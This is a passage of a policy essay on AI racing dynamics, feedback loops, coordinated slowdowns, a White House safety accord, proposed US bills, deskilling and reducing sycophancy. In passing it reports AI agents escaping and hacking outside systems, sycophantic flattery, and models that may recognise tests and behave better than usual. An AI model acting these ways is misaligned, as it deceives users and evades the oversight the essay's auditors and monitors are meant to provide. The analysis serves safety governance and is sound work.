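Developers also don't always race more when pausing would set them back further. OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026 even though this delayed its research, although Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow the development of the most advanced AI on its own. Faster progress could also frighten developers into stopping sooner, as in the models where firms slow down once the danger is high enough.

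### When does a loop feed itself?

Two links can form a loop. For example, competition could lead a company to rely more on AI, which could make it less willing to slow down and so put more pressure on its rivals. The *gain* of a loop is how much each turn adds compared with the turn before, and it equals the strengths of the links multiplied together. If each unit of pressure adds 1.5 units of reliance, and each unit of reliance adds 0.8 units of pressure, the gain is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.

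The table starts with one extra unit of pressure and follows it for five turns.

| Turn | Added, gain 0.8 | Total, gain 0.8 | Added, gain 1.2 | Total, gain 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 2.44 | 1.44 | 3.64 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 2.95 | 1.73 | 5.37 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 3.36 | 2.07 | 7.44 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 3.69 | 2.49 | 9.93 |

A loop is self-reinforcing in the strict sense only if its gain is above one, so that each turn adds more than the last. With a gain of 1.2, for example, the total grows until something changes the gain. A loop with a gain of 0.8 adds less each turn, but it can still matter because the total approaches five times the original push.

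A gain above one can't last forever, since a company can't delegate more than all of its work. A loop's speed also depends on how long each turn takes. With a gain of 1.2, the amount added each turn doubles roughly every four turns. That takes about a year if a turn lasts three months, as it might between model releases, but 40 years if a turn lasts a decade, as it might when a profession stops training successors. The loops between racing and sycophancy could therefore be much faster than any loop that depends on a whole profession losing its skills.

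The evidence on the six links is too thin to calculate their gain. There is more evidence about a related loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research and so produces better AI. But a doubled pace of research doesn't prove that the loop's gain is above one. If AI first raised the pace from 1 to 1.5 and the loop's gain were 0.5, further increases of 0.25, 0.125 and so on would bring the pace close to 2, where it would level off.

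A gain above one would mean that research keeps speeding up by larger and larger amounts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's threshold also requires that the trend, if it continued, would probably bring even greater acceleration, so the company implied that it expects this when it decided that it had met the threshold. Cotra points out, however, that as ideas get harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace. She still takes runaway growth seriously, and calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

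The research loop could strengthen the links between the enablers, though it isn't an enabler itself. Faster research makes a lead more valuable and gives companies a stronger reason to delegate work to AI. It also leaves them less time to notice what expertise their staff have lost through delegation.

### What holds the loops back

Users can slow a loop by complaining, as ChatGPT's most vocal users did as soon as HH came out. But HH's flattery was obvious, and milder flattery in the version that replaced it lasted for months. Later complaints pushed the other way, because people missed the older model's warmth.

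Lawsuits give a company a more lasting reason to be careful. By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued in August. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, and it has since added alerts for parents and reminders to take breaks. The suits may have hastened these changes, though OpenAI's own research and public reports of harm also gave it reasons to act. The growth memo came only two months after the Raine suit, so legal pressure did not end the competition for users.

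Customers who need reliable work can slow the delegation of work to AI. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, argued in May that a new record for how long a model could work alone wouldn't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. This caution gives their staff more time to practise. But it has less effect inside AI companies, which are delegating their own work quickly and where unnoticed mistakes could affect the next generation of models.

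Incidents can also make developers slow down, as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did, but only after something has gone wrong and somebody has noticed. On 2 November, Anthropic added to its prospectus an admission that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. When the gain is above one, each turn adds more than the last, so delay makes the problem larger. In the example with a gain of 1.2, a company that acts on the fifth turn faces an addition about twice as large as on the first.

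Lawsuits and insurance also work best for harms that a company could pay for. Anthropic warns investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a company, a larger one would cost it no more, so the threat of damages gives it little extra reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

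## What would weaken these three factors, and at what cost?

Complaints and lawsuits usually address the enablers only after somebody has been hurt, but companies and governments could act earlier. The argument for targeting the enablers is that one measure may lower several risks. For example, a company that tests a model for longer has more time to find out whether the model pursues unintended aims or helps people make weapons.

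A measure that lowers several risks can still reduce the total risk less than one that lowers a single risk. Suppose that loss of control, a biological attack and a cyberattack each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, or about 3 in 1,000 together. A safeguard that only halves the biological risk brings the total down to 2.5 in 1,000. A measure against racing that lowers all three risks by a tenth brings it down to 2.7 in 1,000. To reduce the total more than the safeguard does, the measure against racing would have to lower each risk by more than a sixth.

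It may well fail to do that. Competition, working habits and people's desire for praise have many causes, and no single law or company controls them. Direct safeguards are also easier to judge. A developer can plant flaws in a model and find out within weeks how many its monitors catch, while a program to train more experts might take ten years to produce any.

But enablers also affect how much a direct safeguard helps. In Gan's model, racing labs responded to better safety research by speeding up, which cancelled about a quarter of the benefit. The most promising measures probably weaken an enabler and support a particular safeguard at the same time. An example is a delay that a company uses for security work.

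### Proposals to slow down together

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause or slow development of the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Axios describes Anthropic as the first leading developer to make this call explicitly, and reports that Claude was by then writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code.

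The employees' petition of 28 July asked for less. The signatories wanted the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026: *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and they asked the American government to "support an international effort" to build them (MLex 2026: *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement (thezvi: *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). A copy of the list made on the first day has 1,134 signatories (akrolsmir 2026: *Pacing the Frontier*). Nearly half of them worked at Anthropic, so the total doesn't show how common the view was elsewhere, but the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had also signed.

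In September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
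3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei thinks the second needs government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably under competition law, which restricts what rivals may agree to. He argues that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work would now greatly reduce the risk.

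On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legal speed limits on AI that improves AI. It proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait.

If only the newest model could build its successor, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait would allow four. When models are months apart, a 14-day wait makes little difference. It would matter much more if the cycle shrank to a few weeks, which is the runaway Amodei wants to prevent. But developers can keep using the previous model for research during the wait, so even a 90-day wait would delay each new model by less than 90 days.

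Anthropic also postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is a good example of using a delay to strengthen a direct safeguard, though the number of fixes doesn't show how many of the issues were dangerous. Better evidence would be a drop in how often outside testers broke in after the delay.

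### Too self-interested or too timid?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing everyone down. A rule that held back every developer equally would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead. That is a good reason for someone else to write the rule, but it doesn't mean the rule would fail.

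Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the plan is far too weak. He supposes that six generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its own AI, so a 14-day wait for each would gain 84 days. By the same calculation, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, which is close to the year or two that Amodei says would make a real difference.

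Häggström argues that a company on track to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei rejects a full stop because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, would sacrifice great benefits, and isn't necessary for safety. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Much of the disagreement depends on what rivals would do next. In Gan's model, the risk fell when one lab almost stopped, but it fell much more under a shared rule.

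A slowdown should reduce the risk of losing control more than the risk of misuse, because criminals can keep using models that are already public while defenders wait for better ones. It would also delay medical advances. Amodei, who favours pacing, mentions that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If companies kept buying chips during a pause, they could make up some of the lost time soon after it ended.

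### Checking that rivals keep their word

Outsiders can see a new data centre or a newly released model, but not which model a company's researchers used last week, so a waiting period on internal research is very hard to verify without people inside the company. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verification and compares them with the supervisors who work inside some banks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a moderate pace only if each can quickly see what the other is doing, so evaluators who report promptly might enable firms to keep an agreement.

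Evaluators would also have to be free to publish what they find. Because Anthropic removed so much of the evidence from METR's assessment, a rival deciding whether to slow down would have had to trust METR's summary. If evaluators never published anything that embarrassed their host company, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company was behaving well or the evaluators had become too close to it. Information could also leak through evaluators with deep access, which could spread dangerous capabilities.

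Even honest evaluators may lack suitable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed federal framework, objects that researchers have no agreed way to test for loss of control or for AI that improves itself. The framework would leave a government centre to develop these tests later, together with the companies the centre is supposed to evaluate. The framework also attaches legal duties to "severe risk" without defining the term.

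### What the White House accord leaves out

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to receive all the reports.

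Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). Amodei described the accord as only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to set control standards and arrange board reviews in January. The Chinese news report *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (IT之家, 2026) notes that nobody has yet fully defined the "key areas" the new controls must monitor.

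None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, or tests whether its reviewers could still find a fault without AI. The layers are also less independent than they look, because the company employs or hires everyone in the first three and the board committee depends on their reports. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, such warnings should reach the board committee, which would help if its members were willing to delay a launch.

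Who pays the auditor also matters. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied auditors who checked factories for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor, and these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned other auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. A similar arrangement would improve the accord, and surprise rechecks would show whether the auditors were doing their job.

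### Three proposals in Congress

Binding rules would have to come from legislation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Conditions for release | Limits on pace |
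|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Not addressed directly |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval needed for each advanced model | Not addressed directly |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government standards | Regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow |

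The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a backer from each party. It would also let the regulator require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Of the proposals, this one comes closest to protecting human expertise, because staff can't meaningfully oversee work they don't understand. Emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost immediately, but most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, as long as Gan's racing labs needed for the whole takeoff.

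Licensing should reduce any danger that the tests can detect, but it also gives officials power they could use to favour friendly companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei therefore wants officials to be able to block a model only for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A licensing office would also need enough time to make decisions, because a fixed timetable could lead it to rush them, as deadlines seem to have done at the American drug regulator.

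The draft SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. This should discourage careless releases, except where the damage would exceed what a company could pay. But liability can make staff reluctant to write down their worries, because a plaintiff may later read them in court. Researchers could test whether such a law works by comparing how long companies test their models, and how many incidents follow, in places with and without one.

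### Slowing down without China

Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026). American companies would lose some of their lead if they slowed down and Chinese companies didn't. This matters more when the lead is small. A three-month delay would cut a one-year lead to nine months, but it would leave a country with a two-month lead one month behind.

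Amodei wants to negotiate with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But the Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that by early October Trump was again turning down cooperation. The two countries' presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

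A hotline between governments could stop one from mistaking an attack by an escaped AI system for a deliberate act of war, though it wouldn't slow the race. A government might also use it to lie about an attack it had ordered. One sign that the hotline was working would be each side learning of the other's incidents through it before the press reported them.

### Keeping people in practice

Far fewer AI researchers work on skill loss than on misuse. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025, and found ten on threats to thinking and mental health and none on deskilling. A keyword search will miss some work, and researchers in medicine and education publish elsewhere. Still, *Brainrot* argues plausibly that companies have little financial reason to encourage people to use their products less, and that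 slow harm to users' abilities is harder to identify than a violent image or a racist answer.

The table lists four remedies.

| Measure | Risk it should lower | Risk it might raise | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular work without AI | Failed recovery when AI stops working | Everyday errors during practice | Unaided scores hold steady over several years |
| An attempt before seeing AI advice | Misaligned or faulty AI that reviewers trust too readily | Rejection of correct warnings | People accept fewer wrong suggestions and as many correct ones |
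| Secretly planted faults | Misaligned or faulty AI that reviewers no longer notice | Harm from a fault that nobody removes | Reviewers catch a larger share over time |
| Protected training posts | A shortage of people who can oversee or replace AI | Misuse by people trained in dangerous skills | More beginners later pass unaided tests |

Aviation has the most experience with required practice. Since 2019 American airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings and to recover from a full stall, the two problems that the crew of Air France Flight 447 failed to handle. Airline crashes are too rare for the accident rate to show whether this has helped. Testing pilots' manual flying skills would be another way to measure the effect, but in 2016 the transport department's inspector general found that the aviation regulator had no adequate way to assess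 them.

The kind of practice matters as well as the amount. In a 2013 simulator study, Casner and two colleagues gave airline pilots emergencies they had often rehearsed. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came in the way they had rehearsed, but much less reliably when they came as a surprise. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues found that pilots trained on varied and unpredictable faults coped better with a new surprise than those trained on predictable ones. An annual drill in which everyone knows the AI is about to fail would probably teach less than an unannounced one.

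Practice without AI can leave some patients worse off. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, the less experienced doctors' detection rate was 7.6 percentage points higher with AI than before it arrived. If AI caused the whole difference, doing one procedure in ten without it would mean, for them, finding growths in about eight fewer patients per thousand. The experienced doctors did no better with AI, so their patients would have lost little or nothing from the same practice.

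Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's avoids some of that drawback. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other designs, including one that made people wait for the advice, on 199 people. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but people rated the most effective designs worst. A company competing for users is therefore unlikely to adopt them voluntarily. Committing first also had a side effect in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022), where those who recorded their own reading first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

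Airports already test screeners with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screeners notice. A software company could do the same with flaws in code, as long as it removed them before release. Telling a detection rate of 80 per cent from one of 70 per cent takes roughly 290 planted flaws for each rate, which is more than one person would see, so the company would have to pool the results of a whole team.

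Training posts are the slowest remedy, and employers can meet a training requirement without producing new experts. Britain introduced a levy on large employers in 2017 to pay for apprenticeships. The number of new apprentices then fell, and a growing share of the places went to higher-level courses, often for people who already had jobs. A scheme to protect beginners would have to reserve the money for them. Even then, it would take years to produce experts, so it couldn't help with a crisis in the next two or three years, though it might prevent a shortage in the 2040s.

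### Making assistants less agreeable

Developers can change an AI system much faster than a profession can change its training. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google gave models extra training on simple examples in which a claim's truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion of it. The models then repeated users' opinions up to 10 per cent less often. OpenAI reported a much larger drop in ordinary use when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. In early measurements on a random sample of replies, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying ones. OpenAI had changed much else about the model, so we can't tell from these figures which change was responsible.

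Developers can also reduce sycophancy by changing a model's internal activity. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, found patterns of activity linked to sycophancy and other traits. Suppressing a pattern while the model answered reduced the trait but could also make the model worse at general knowledge questions. Adjusting the activity during training avoided most of that loss.

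Penalising agreement in the reward can cause needless disagreement. In the earlier example about antibiotics and colds, raters gave the agreeing answer 0.41 more reward than the correction, so a penalty of 0.41 would cancel their bias. But if another user makes a correct but unpopular claim, raters might prefer agreement only 55 per cent of the time, which gives it an advantage of 0.20. The same penalty would then leave agreement at a disadvantage of about 0.20. With a training strength of 5, a model that agreed with the correct user half the time before training would agree only about 26 per cent of the time afterwards. The penalty should therefore apply only where the user is wrong, and somebody has to be able to identify those cases.

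A test that can block a release needs to count both agreement with false claims and failure to agree with true ones. Suppose model A agrees with 10 per cent of users' false claims and 95 per cent of their true ones, while model B agrees with 5 per cent of the false claims and 60 per cent of the true ones. B would do better on a test that counts only agreement with false claims. But if users are right 80 per cent of the time, B gives the wrong response in 33 per cent of cases and A in 6 per cent. B could even be more dangerous, because people who get used to pointless objections may ignore a serious one.

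Such a test should make an assistant less likely to approve a faulty safety analysis or a reckless military plan because its user wants approval. But a test that can block a release also creates pressure to pass it, especially when a rival is about to launch. The company could train the model on similar questions, or the model might recognise the test and behave better than usual. An outside auditor with secret questions would reduce both problems, and samples from real conversations would show whether the improvement lasted after release. The accord's "key areas" are still open, so the companies could add sycophancy to what their new auditors check.

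Independent advice can help even if the first assistant keeps flattering the leader. In the example where a sycophantic model endorses the leader's plan, the endorsement raises the chance that the plan is sound only from 50 to 55 per cent. If a separate, honest adviser also endorses the plan, the chance rises to 85 per cent, and if the adviser rejects it, the chance drops to 13 per cent.

The second adviser doesn't always have to be a different model. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about a story they couldn't read. Those who judged a debate between two AI systems arguing for different answers were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those without this help. Because each system had a side to defend, neither could simply agree with the judge. But the questions had known answers in a text that the debaters could quote, and there is no such text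 for a war plan or an untested AI system. Without one, a debate might make a weak case sound as good as a strong one, and delay an urgent decision.

Organisations could also avoid telling the second adviser what the first one concluded or which answer the leader wants. They could then record how often the second opinion changed a decision and how those decisions turned out. If it never changed one, either the leader's plans were already very good or the leader was ignoring the advice.
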